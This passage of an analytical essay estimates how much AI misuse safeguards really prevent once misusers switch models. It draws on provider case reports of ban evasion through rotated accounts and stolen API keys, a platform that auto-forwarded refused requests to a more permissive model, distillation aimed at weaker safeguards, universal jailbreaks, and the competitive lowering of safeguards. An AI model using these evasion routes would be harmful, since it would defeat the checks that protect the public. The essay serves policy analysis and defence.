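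But the same review supports the assumption that matters most for substitution. Terrorists weigh costs, risks and the likelihood of success, and they have switched targets quickly when security tightened at the first. Sri Bhashyam and Montibeller conclude that terrorists have bounded rationality, meaning they pursue their goals with limited information and imperfect judgement. Such attackers will often switch targets, but not always to the most damaging alternative. So if the damage figures are right, a game-theoretic model's result is closer to the low end of the range for the net effect than to its centre.

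Adversarial risk analysis is a compromise between the two approaches. The defender puts probabilities on the attacker's aims and beliefs, works out what the attacker would do in each case, and averages the results. *An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes it as a hybrid of game theory and risk analysis that drops the standard assumption of common knowledge, under which each side knows what the other knows. In the example with defences X and Y, suppose there is a 60% chance that the attacker notices the defence and adapts, and a 40% chance of attack 2 regardless. Expected damage is then 7.4 with X and 6.5 with Y, if the defender still divides the attacker's response to Y equally. X does better than Y only if the chance of adaptation is below 37.5%, so the defender needs only a rough idea of how observant the attacker is.

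### Errors in the correction

An analyst can also correct too much, most easily by counting adaptation twice. The published Dutch estimate that immobilisers cut car theft by 40% already allows for displacement, and taking off another third would reduce it to 27%. The falls in hospital admissions and denial-of-service attacks in the first table are also totals, so they already include any substitution that had occurred by the time they were measured. They need an allowance for how long the effect lasts, but not a discount for m. An analyst would also count adaptation twice by applying a substitution discount after experts had already lowered their estimate of the threat to a newly fenced depot and raised it for the depot across the river.

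Ignoring diffusion of benefits also makes a discount too large. Some models allow m to vary only between 0 and 1, which biases the average upward even though it seems cautious. Suppose four small projects have estimated m values of −0.4, −0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, and the differences are due to chance. The average is zero, but an analyst who replaces the negative values with zero gets 0.125 and deducts an eighth of the benefit for displacement that did not occur.

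Another mistake is to treat a worst case as a forecast. Brown and colleagues describe their model's result as a reasonable upper bound on expected damage, which is suitable for choosing between defences but not for comparison with an average. If a government compares the worst-case loss from terrorism with the expected loss from earthquakes, it will spend too much on terrorism, even if both figures are correct.

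A defence can still be worth buying after a large discount for substitution. Suppose each cable theft costs society $20,000, thieves make 100 attempts a year, and the alarms cost $200,000 a year. The static estimate of the benefit is $1 million. The high value of m reduces that by 70%, to about $300,000, which is still more than the alarms cost. The railway should reject them only if it has a better use for the money, and it should allow for substitution when estimating the benefit of that alternative too.

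## What AI misusers do when one model is closed to them

Analysts have much less evidence for estimating a substitution share for AI misuse than for car theft. AI developers describe some of the misusers they catch, and researchers test what alternative models can do, but neither source shows how many misusers switch to another model and how many give up.

Someone who gets a refusal or loses an account can try the same model again through a new account or somebody else's. They can switch to another company's model, or to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. They can also carry on without AI, or give up. These responses belong to different terms of the formula for the retention ratio.

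| Response | Place in the formula |
|---|---|
| New account, or stolen or resold access to the same model | p₁, which is then higher than a test with one account suggests |
| A less guarded closed model | s, with q depending mostly on that model's safeguards |
| An open-weight model | s, with q depending mostly on that model's ability |
| Working without AI | s if the analyst counts all harm, d if only the harm that AI adds |
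| Giving up | d |

Suppose a gang of fraudsters steals $100,000 a month with a model's help and $60,000 without it. If the gang loses the model and carries on unaided, it still steals $60,000 a month, but the $40,000 that AI added is gone. Before looking for a value of s, an analyst has to decide whether to count all the harm or only the part that AI added.

### New accounts and other people's access

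Bans often fail to keep a determined user out. Anthropic reports that one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news. The Chinese technology company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. When Anthropic banned the pool, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second one. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the operator of a platform that gave virologists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service, but the operator returned within days.

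These cases are good evidence that bans can fail but weak evidence of how often they do, because someone who left for good after one ban would probably not be written up as a case study.

Other misusers rely on stolen access keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. A French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment, took keys from their victims' systems and switched to those keys for their attacks. They used one for about three weeks.

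Stealing a key to an AI model looks like substitution, but a defence may not have caused the theft. Anthropic points out that a stolen key lets the thief work at the owner's expense and under the owner's name, and that the thief can also sell it. An intruder might want one for those reasons even with a working account. A stolen key also gives access to the same model, so the model's refusals should still apply, but identity checks and bans become less effective because the account belongs to a real customer.

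Brokers sell stolen keys to resellers, who offer cheap access to people who can't or won't sign up. Buyers don't always get the model they pay for. One group sold what it called discounted Claude access, but passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Conversely, according to Anthropic, the Chinese developer Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests for its Kimi model to Claude over ten days without its customers' knowledge, and DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, did much the same. Interviews with misusers could therefore give a wrong value for s even if everybody answered honestly, because someone who reported moving from Claude to Kimi might still have been using Claude.

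### Moving between companies

*Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), a report by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, describes an influence campaign that a competitor, Anthropic, exposed on its model Claude in 2025. OpenAI linked the campaign to the people behind "A2Z", an operation it had disrupted the year before. In another case, after OpenAI passed on a tip about a repeat offender on its own service, Anthropic found someone using Claude to write Kenyan political posts in batches of 50.

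A misuser who uses several models for different jobs isn't substituting one for another. A Chinese studio that ran more than 20 deceptive dating apps used Claude for the conversations, a smaller model to suggest replies for its human workers, and a third to make pictures. Claude could not generate images, so the Bangladeshi operator had it write image prompts, probably for other companies' models. Losing one model might stop such an operation rather than shift that model's work to the others. Still, a misuser who already has accounts with several companies can probably switch faster than one who has to start from nothing.

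In two of Anthropic's cases, safeguards clearly caused a switch. If Claude would refuse a request, the virologists' platform automatically sent it to a competitor's more permissive model, so the adaptation lag for a single refused request was close to zero.

The other case involves Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer also known as Z.ai. It tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model, Opus 4.6, and to another American company's leading model. Anthropic states that they chose these models specifically because they judged the safeguards to be weaker. This is unusually direct evidence of motive, but an ordinary fraudster might not search as hard as Zhipu, which wanted training data and had specialists who could compare models.

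### A campaign that went ahead after a refusal

In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. The plan included negative comments online and complaints to politicians from people posing as foreign residents. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the model refused to advise on it. At the end of the month, the same user asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. The status report covered most of the plan's themes and listed hashtags the operators had launched. OpenAI's investigators found one of these hashtags on several websites, next to memes that did not appear to come from OpenAI's models.

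A static estimate based on tests would count this refusal as a complete success, even though the campaign went ahead. The campaign reached almost nobody. The YouTube videos that OpenAI found had at most four views each, and the most popular meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that social media companies removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

The refusal may have contributed to this failure, but the same unit's other work did badly too. The user recorded that the unit had made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150, or about 0.3%, received over 300 shares or comments. At that success rate, a campaign planned with ChatGPT's help would probably have failed as well, so the refusal prevented little harm.

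It is also unclear what the operators used instead. One account that posted the memes labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, so another model may have taken over part of the work. In a monthly report, the user claimed that teams in the province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight models, on their own machines. OpenAI could not confirm this. Even if true, the claim concerns the teams' work in general, and they may have chosen local models for secrecy or cost rather than because ChatGPT had refused their requests.

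OpenAI's 2025 report describes a group of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT for phishing (tricking people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files) and researched how to automate more of the work with DeepSeek. OpenAI banned the accounts but could not establish whether the group went ahead with the automation, or with which model.

Some projects outlast a ban because the misuser no longer needs the model. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished platform ran on local models, so Anthropic's ban on the account stopped further design work but not the surveillance. Counting that ban as a prevented harm would be wrong even if the consultant never replaced Claude with another model for design work.

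### Why the most guarded models seldom appear

Anthropic's misuse cases run from December 2025 to August 2026 and involve its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Except for one distillation case, none involves Fable or the Mythos class, which have stronger safeguards. This could be because the safeguards deterred misusers, because misusers moved to less guarded models, or because few of them could get access or few were caught.

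Refusals may deter some misusers, but the case studies are poorly suited to showing it. People who try Fable once, are refused and give up leave little to investigate. Anthropic also can't tell them apart from people who try Fable once and then go to a competitor.

There is more direct evidence that misusers move to other models. Besides the Zhipu case, Anthropic describes a researcher who spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The researcher used only Sonnet 4 and, after its withdrawal, Haiku 4.5, both from Anthropic's weakest class of models. Anthropic attributes this to its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests on its stronger models, but does not describe any attempt by the researcher to use those models. It estimates that the help was mainly clerical and much less useful than a stronger model's would have been. If Anthropic is right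 on both points, this was benign displacement. In the formula, such a case adds to s but has a low qH.

The simplest explanation for Mythos's absence is that the general public can't use it. At least one criminal wanted an unreleased Claude model and attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, but every attempt to reach the model failed. Limited access may also partly explain Fable's absence, since Anthropic launched Fable 5 during 2026 and misusers could not have used it for the whole period.

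Detection is the hardest explanation to assess. A misuser skilled enough to get past Fable's safeguards might also be skilled enough to avoid detection, and Anthropic does not publish every case it finds. Even on the models where it caught misusers, its safeguards performed unevenly. One Iranian user had nine of ten openly malicious requests refused, but the safeguards were less consistent with the user's other work.

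The best-supported explanation for Fable's rarity in the case studies is therefore that would-be misusers moved elsewhere, but only two cases support this directly, and one of them depends on Anthropic's own interpretation. The pattern can't be used to estimate s, because Fable would be just as rare whether 90% of its would-be misusers had moved elsewhere or 90% had given up.

### Open-weight models as the alternative

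An open-weight model matters more to a risk model than another company's service, because no provider can ban its users or withdraw it. British officials already see attackers using such models. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports on a November 2026 post by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Familiar weaknesses exploited faster*. The agency had observed a marked rise since September in attacks assisted by AI. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". (An API is the connection through which software uses a model.)

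The post shows that attackers have alternatives, but not that safeguards caused them to switch. It does not give the split between open models and resellers, or the number of attackers who had first tried a guarded model. Some may be newcomers who started with an open model because it was cheap, and they would count as new entrants, not towards s.

Open-weight models do little to block misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, a model from Zhipu, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks or dual-use biology tasks. The main limit on a misuser who switches to such a model is therefore the model's ability.

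Several groups have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed models. In mid-2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap in cyber skills at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. On short tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders, so neither result shows how the models would do against a well-guarded network.

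The research group Epoch AI puts the cyber gap at six to seven months in an October 2026 analysis listed in its *Open-weight models*. The gap in general ability seems shorter, as Epoch AI found that it averaged four months between January and May 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

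The choice of test can change these figures a lot. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Raschka's figure of three months, the gap would be nearly six months.

### What the gap says about substitution

The gap is an estimate of when an alternative of equal ability will exist, so it sets a minimum adaptation lag only for misusers who need the very best model and can't get it by other means. If a scammer's messages require only what models could do two years ago, for example, a good enough open-weight model is already available, and the lag is the time it takes to set it up.

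The gap also doesn't show how many people will move once the alternative exists. Suppose a closed model introduces a new ability, its safeguards stop all misuse of that ability, and an open-weight model with the same ability appears six months later. If 60% of would-be misusers move that day and nobody moves earlier, s averages 0.45 over the first two years.

| Gap | Share who move when it closes | Average s over two years |
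|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| 3 months | 0.6 | 0.53 |
| 6 months | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| 6 months | 0.9 | 0.68 |

Halving the gap changes the average much less than varying the share of misusers who move to another model within its plausible range. Researchers have measured the gap several times, but nobody in this debate has provided a figure for the share.

Restricting closed models still matters when open models are six months behind, because defenders can use that time to find and repair weaknesses with the better model. AISI describes the gap as preparation time in this sense. Harm prevented during those months counts even if every misuser switches to open models afterwards. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) therefore goes too far in taking the progress of open models as a reason to think that restricting closed ones no longer matters. AISI also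 warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in cyber skill that it saw in two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, in April 2026.

Uren's argument is stronger for abilities that open models already have. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. A closed model that refused to do this would protect Firefox users only from attackers who did not know about GLM 5.3 or could not run it.

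A low price can also make the alternative model more harmful than its ability suggests. In AISI's network simulation, one run cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, so the analyst should allow for extra attempts. But DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far through the attack, and extra attempts add no harm if they all stall at the same step.

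Distillation may shorten the gap. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to extract cyber skills from American models shortly before releasing GLM 5.3, and argues that a copied model does not inherit the original's safeguards. If distillation contributed much to GLM 5.3, weak protection of one closed model helped create an alternative to all closed models. However, Anthropic competes with Zhipu and does not show how much of GLM 5.3's skill came from copying.

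### Why one provider's bans cannot supply the share

A provider sees only what people do on its own service, so it can't tell from its own records whether a banned user has given up, moved to a competitor or started running an open-weight model at home. Tips from other companies identify a few of those who moved to a competitor, but no company can observe and report what someone does with a model on a private machine.

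Suppose a provider bans 1,000 misusers. It later finds 150 of them on new accounts, and another company finds 50 others on its own model. The remaining 800 may all have given up or may all have moved to other models, so s, the share who moved, could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.85.

Real ban data are worse than this because they count accounts rather than people. The Bangladeshi operator would appear as 29 misusers and Alibaba as thousands. One account can also represent many people. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. If banning that account led ten customers to switch to a competitor and two to give up, the provider would record one departure.

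The accounts a provider studies are also an unrepresentative sample. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It covers only accounts whose activity was known in enough detail to classify, so careful misusers who revealed little are probably underrepresented. The share of accounts rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second, though Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. A fall in detected misuse after a new safeguard would also be ambiguous, since misusers might have stopped, left the provider or learned to hide.

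Neither the two companies nor the National Cyber Security Centre gives a substitution share for AI misuse, and the tests of open-weight models were not designed to find one. To measure it, researchers would have to count harm before and after a restriction, on both the restricted service and its alternatives. They might be able to do this when a website for making sexual deepfakes closes, for example, if they also counted new images from other sites and from software that people run at home. They would have to allow for growth, as with card fraud.

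Providers could make such a study easier by introducing safeguards in stages. If a company tightened its refusals for one type of scam several months before it did so for other types, fraud agencies could compare victims' reports of each type. If the refusals worked as intended but reports of that scam did not fall, either the scammers had found another way to do the work or the model had never contributed much. To tell which, the agencies would need evidence of the tools the scammers were using.

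## Discounting safeguard effectiveness in an AI safety case

A developer may want to release a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack, arguing that its safeguards keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how such an argument could use tests of the safeguards to estimate yearly harm. The paper lists its assumptions, so readers can see where the argument treats attackers' choices as fixed and which conclusions this affects.

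### From red-team time to expected harm

The example concerns a hypothetical AI assistant and a lone novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. The assistant's safeguards include refusals, classifiers, identity checks, account bans and daily repairs of known weaknesses.

Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the help a novice would need. Paid red-teamers then try to get answers to these requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 (no help) to 1 (as much help as the same model would give without safeguards). This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent getting past the safeguards. Instead of enforcing bans, which would keep interrupting the test, the developer notes when a ban would have occurred and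 adds a time penalty. A separate red team measures how long it takes to get around the identity checks.

The next step uses a time-cost curve, which gives a novice's chance of success for each amount of time spent on the attempt. Experts estimate one curve for novices without the assistant and, using tests of the model's abilities, another for novices with a version without safeguards. Safeguards stretch the second curve along the time axis, because novices must spend part of their time evading them.

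Suppose a novice works through one request a day, and getting each request past the safeguards takes another half day. In 90 days the novice completes 60 requests, which would have taken 60 days with the unguarded model. If an unguarded attempt has a 10% chance of success after 90 days and a 3% chance after 60, the safeguards cut the chance for a 90-day attempt from 10% to 3%. (These numbers are invented, like those in the examples below.)

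Novices differ in how long they will persist, which Clymer and colleagues call their willingness to pay. The expected harm per year is

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, p(t) is the time-cost curve and f(t) is the distribution of time that novices will spend. If there are 100 attempts a year and every novice spends 90 days, the formula gives 10 successes a year without safeguards and 3 with them, each multiplied by D.

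The last step is to calculate uplift, the risk with the safeguarded model minus the risk if the developer does not release the model. If 1% of novices would succeed without the assistant, the uplift is 3 − 1 = 2 successes a year. The developer releases the model only if the uplift is below a threshold set in advance.

The paper's formula for the risk without the assistant uses the curve for the unguarded assistant. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the paper defines a curve for novices without the assistant but never uses it in an equation. Anyone who copied the formula would calculate an uplift of 3 − 10 = −7 and conclude that releasing the model reduces risk.

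### Assumptions that keep attackers in place

Two of the model's six assumptions exclude substitution. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, so safeguards deter nobody from starting. The other is that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would to an unguarded model, but spend more time on evasion. A novice who meets a refusal therefore keeps working on the same assistant until the time runs out, rather than trying another model. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk.

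Fixing the number of attempts is conservative if the safeguards deter some novices, but the assumption about requests can understate risk. Suppose that, with the safeguards in place, a novice who persists with the assistant has a 0.5% chance of success, compared with 1% for a novice who never uses it. The equations then give a negative uplift because they assume the novice keeps using the assistant, when the novice could return to the methods that gave the 1% chance. A developer can correct this by giving each novice the better of the two curves, which makes the uplift in this example zero.

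Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden failure of the safeguards, caused by a universal jailbreak (a simple method of getting the model to answer any request). Risk rises gradually because novices need months to complete an attempt. It takes three months to pass the threshold, while the developer has promised to repair the safeguards or restrict access within one month.

The three months depend on the example's settings, and they measure how long attempts take to succeed, not how long attackers take to switch models. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change the rate or spacing of attempts, but people using other models might move to the one that has just become easier to misuse. If risk rose roughly linearly and these newcomers made it rise three times as fast, it would pass the threshold after one month and the developer would have no margin left.

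Red-team results already include much of the adaptation by attackers who keep targeting the same model. Red-teamers can rephrase a request, split it into parts, look for jailbreaks online and buy them on a novice's budget. They can also use other AI models to help, though only the tested assistant's answers count. The 3% success rate therefore accounts for novices who try again with new wording or a new account. An analyst who also included these novices in the substitution share would count their adaptation twice.

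### Added risk and prevented harm

A developer might make either of two claims about the same model:

- **Added risk:** "This model adds little risk."
- **Prevented harm:** "These safeguards prevent this much harm."

The added-risk claim compares a world with the safeguarded model to a world without it. Clymer and colleagues defend a claim of this kind. Misusers' switching to another company's model does not weaken such a claim, because they could have used that model anyway.

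The prevented-harm claim compares the safeguarded model with the same model without safeguards. In the example, a test-based static estimate is that safeguards prevent 7 successful attacks per 100 attempts, reducing the number from 10 to 3. This estimate is too high if misusers who leave succeed more often elsewhere than they would have against the safeguards. A developer needs the prevented-harm claim to decide how much to spend on safeguards or how many legitimate requests it is worth refusing, and a government needs it to decide whether to require safeguards by law.

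A different weakness of the added-risk claim is that it depends on the baseline. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), developers typically ask whether a model significantly helps people with limited expertise "compared to other available resources". Companies choose different baselines. For known biological and chemical threats, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

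If the baseline includes today's models, each improvement by a rival makes a model's uplift look smaller, although nobody is any safer. Suppose a rival releases a model that gives novices a 4% chance of success. The baseline rises from 1 success per 100 attempts to 4, and the safeguarded model's uplift falls from 2 extra successes per 100 attempts to zero. Progress by rivals does not change uplift measured against a baseline fixed in the past.

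### How much of the benefit survives

The table shows how much of the static estimate of 7 remains when misusers can use an alternative model, assuming that nobody gives up and that a successful attack does the same damage whichever model the attacker used.

| Success rate with the best alternative | Misusers who switch | Overall success rate | Attacks prevented per 100 attempts | Retention ratio |
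|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | All | 4% | 6 | 0.86 |
| 8% | Half | 5.5% | 4.5 | 0.64 |
| 8% | All | 8% | 2 | 0.29 |
| 10% | All | 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the safeguards keep most of their value even though every misuser has left, because the alternative is only slightly better than the safeguarded model. The benefit would be between 6 and 7 whatever share of misusers switched, so that share is not worth measuring. When the alternative reaches 8%, the benefit could be anywhere from 2 to 7 depending on the share, so measuring it becomes important.

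It therefore makes sense to measure the alternative first. It is also easier to measure than the share of attackers who switch, since a red team can put the same requests to other models.

Better alternative models strengthen the claim that releasing a model adds little risk, but weaken the claim that its safeguards prevent much harm. Suppose every attacker uses whichever model gives the best chance of success, and the developer's model without safeguards succeeds in 10% of attempts. If the best alternative succeeds in 4%, releasing the model without safeguards would add 6 successes per 100 attempts, and the safeguards prevent those 6. If the alternative succeeds in 8%, both figures fall to 2. A developer therefore can't consistently argue that its model adds little risk because equally capable models are freely available, and also credit its safeguards with preventing most of the harm.

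### Attackers who respond to AI's abilities

The cyber risk models from the non-profit SaferAI do not assume a fixed number of attempts. Murray and colleagues built nine models, each for a different kind of attack. In each model, every factor from the number of attackers to the damage per successful attack can change with AI's scores on two tests of hacking skill. Murray and colleagues compare the results with a baseline in which attackers make little or no use of AI.

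Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one risk model, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates at larger scale. The AI systems of the time raised the total risk in seven of the nine risk models. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the models, so a calculation that fixed the number of attackers and attempts would have missed part of it. But the experts disagreed much more about such quantities than about probabilities, and Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

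The attackers in these models respond to what AI can do rather than to one company's safeguards. A developer could still study substitution by running the models once with the test scores of its own unguarded AI model and once with those of the best alternative. The difference between the two results would be the harm that the safeguards prevent if everyone switches. Suppose the unguarded model would attract 100 attempts a year with a 10% success rate, while the alternative would attract 80 with a 4% success rate. The safeguards would then prevent 6.8 successful attacks a year, compared with 6 if the number of attempts stayed at 100.

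### Adding substitution to the safety case

The safety case of Clymer and colleagues is a tree in which evidence or narrower claims support each broader claim. A developer that wants to claim its safeguards prevent a specific amount of harm could add a branch like this one, which uses the numbers from the example.

| Part | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Claim | Even if every misuser switches to the best available alternative, our safeguards prevent at least 6 successful attacks per 100 attempts. |
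| Evidence on alternatives | Our red team put the same requests to the strongest closed and open-weight models. The best gave a 4% chance of success, compared with 10% for our model without safeguards. |
| Evidence on switching | We have no reliable estimate of the share who would switch, so the claim allows for all of them. |
| Range | 6 to 7 attacks per 100 attempts, or more if the safeguards deter some people altogether. |
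| Expiry | The claim lapses two months after the tests unless we renew it. |
| Triggers | We will review the claim early if any event on the attached list occurs. |

The red team should test closed alternatives with their safeguards in place, since misusers would also have to get past those. It should test open-weight models with their safeguards removed, because anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Some red-teamers should also try combining the safeguarded model with an alternative, because a misuser might get harmless-looking parts of a task from the more capable model and the rest from a model that never refuses.

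The expiry date should depend on how much benefit the developer's decision requires. Suppose the safeguards must prevent at least 4 attacks per 100 attempts to justify their use. If every misuser switches, the safeguards meet that threshold until the alternative's success rate reaches 6%. If that rate is now 4% and rising by about one percentage point a month, the claim should last no more than two months. With good evidence that at most half of misusers would switch, the limit would be 9% and the claim could last five months. The developer can use the same calculation to decide whether a study of switching would be worth its cost.

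An annual review would usually be too slow, given that open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills by roughly four to seven months. Even a two-month expiry date can come too late if a much better alternative appears suddenly, so the developer also needs a list of triggers:

- Another developer releases an open-weight model with comparable ability in the relevant field.
- A competitor weakens its safeguards, or a universal jailbreak for its model becomes public.
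- Someone steals or leaks the weights of a comparable model.
- The cost of running an alternative falls far enough for misusers to make many more attempts.
- Police, fraud agencies or other developers report that the same kind of misuse has increased elsewhere.

Such reviews would fit existing practice. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a summary of the example safety case, expects developers to keep revisiting their assumptions as threats and AI abilities change. Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and these reports could include an expiry date for each claim about safeguards. When OpenAI judges a model's risks acceptable, it records the reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. It could list the release of a comparable open-weight model among those conditions.

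OpenAI gives three examples of events that could require an updated report on a model covered by European Union law: a change in the model's abilities, a riskier use of it and a serious incident. A competitor's release is not among them. OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update its reports, but considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed. This is reasonable for the added-risk claim, since a competitor's release does not make OpenAI's model more dangerous. But a competitor's release is the most likely reason for a prevented-harm estimate to become too high, and these criteria would not cover it.

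### What company policies say about weaker rivals

Several developers already use a form of the substitution argument to decide how strong their safeguards need to be. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, examined the safety policies thirteen organisations had published by October 2025. At least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors, meaning the risk a model adds to what competitors' models already cause.

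OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which remains in use, sets the most detailed conditions for lowering safeguards. According to the text Williams and colleagues reprint, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if another developer releases a system with dangerous abilities and without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are stronger.

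Google may take other public models into account when it judges whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. If another model has the same level of dangerous ability and less effective safeguards, Google considers its own release less likely to increase risk materially. It also warns that some safeguards benefit society much less unless all developers of such models adopt them.

Anthropic changed its policy substantially in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level of ability. The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. If it finds that the industry-wide risk is high and justifies going ahead partly by its small marginal contribution, it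 has to explain:

- how its models and protections compare with those of competitors
- how the comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to inform the public and encourage regulation

When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

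Williams and colleagues show that, from October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3 was therefore a smaller change than the blogger thezvi suggests in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which describes the main change as the end of a commitment not to release potentially unsafe models even if someone else did so first.

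Meta's 2025 policy used the strictest comparison. A model reached the policy's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two companies release equally dangerous models, neither meets this test, even if the scenario would be impossible without at least one of them.

### The dispute over marginal risk

The argument for considering marginal risk is that if misusers can already get the same help from other developers' models, a safeguard may inconvenience legitimate biologists without stopping an attack. Anthropic adds that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. That could happen, but Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

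One objection is that developers can't judge their rivals' models well enough. Williams and colleagues point out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections while still unsure whether the model had passed the relevant threshold. Anthropic would know even less about a competitor's model, and competitors may keep some of their safeguards secret. A developer that compares itself with whichever of many rivals looks most dangerous is also likely to overestimate that rival's risk, because the highest of many uncertain estimates tends to be too high.

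A second objection is that total misuse risk stays the same only if misusers know about the riskier model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using two models together. Williams and colleagues, who name these conditions, consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

In the running example, suppose a rival's model gives misusers an 8% chance of success and half of misusers have stayed with the safeguarded model. The current success rate is then 5.5%, and dropping the safeguards could raise it to 10%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. If the developer takes the rival's 8% as the baseline, it will estimate an increase of only 2 points.

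Using two models together can make the error even larger. If a misuser can try both models and the chances of success with each are independent, the success rate is 10.8% with the safeguards and 17.2% without them, so removing the safeguards adds 6.4 percentage points. Full independence is unlikely, because a novice who can't handle the laboratory work will fail with either model, but assuming that the second model adds nothing is also extreme.

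The third objection is that risk can grow when every developer reasons in the same way. Williams and colleagues describe a sudden version, in which one company drops its safeguards and others follow to stay competitive, and a gradual one, in which small increases in risk accumulate. Suppose the riskiest model on the market gives misusers a 4% chance of success, and five developers in turn each accept one percentage point more than the riskiest model so far. The rate rises to 9%, although each developer could truthfully call its own contribution small.

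OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would prevent this sequence if every developer made and kept it. But it would still let all the other developers lower their safeguards almost to the level of the weakest.

Despite these objections, marginal risk is the right quantity for predicting the effect of one release while other developers' choices stay the same. But it is a poor basis for deciding how strong safeguards should be, because that decision may change those choices. Static estimates have a similar flaw in that they assume attackers' choices stay the same when safeguards change. A developer that relies on marginal risk should therefore also publish the total risk and the harm its safeguards would prevent if competitors matched them. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute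 terms, even if their marginal contribution is limited.

### Safeguards that several developers share

Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Each model gives misusers a 10% chance of success without safeguards and a 3% chance with them, and all misusers choose whichever model is easier to misuse.

| | Company B has no safeguards | Company B has safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A has no safeguards** | 10% | 10% |
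| **Company A has safeguards** | 10% | 3% |

If neither company has safeguards, each can correctly calculate that adding its own would prevent no successful attacks. If both add them, they prevent 7 successful attacks per 100 attempts, which is the full static estimate, so the retention ratio is 1. An analyst who assessed the companies separately and added the results would get zero. Safeguards that depend on each other need to be assessed together. Steering locks showed a similar dependence, working better in West Germany than in Britain because West Germany's covered every car.

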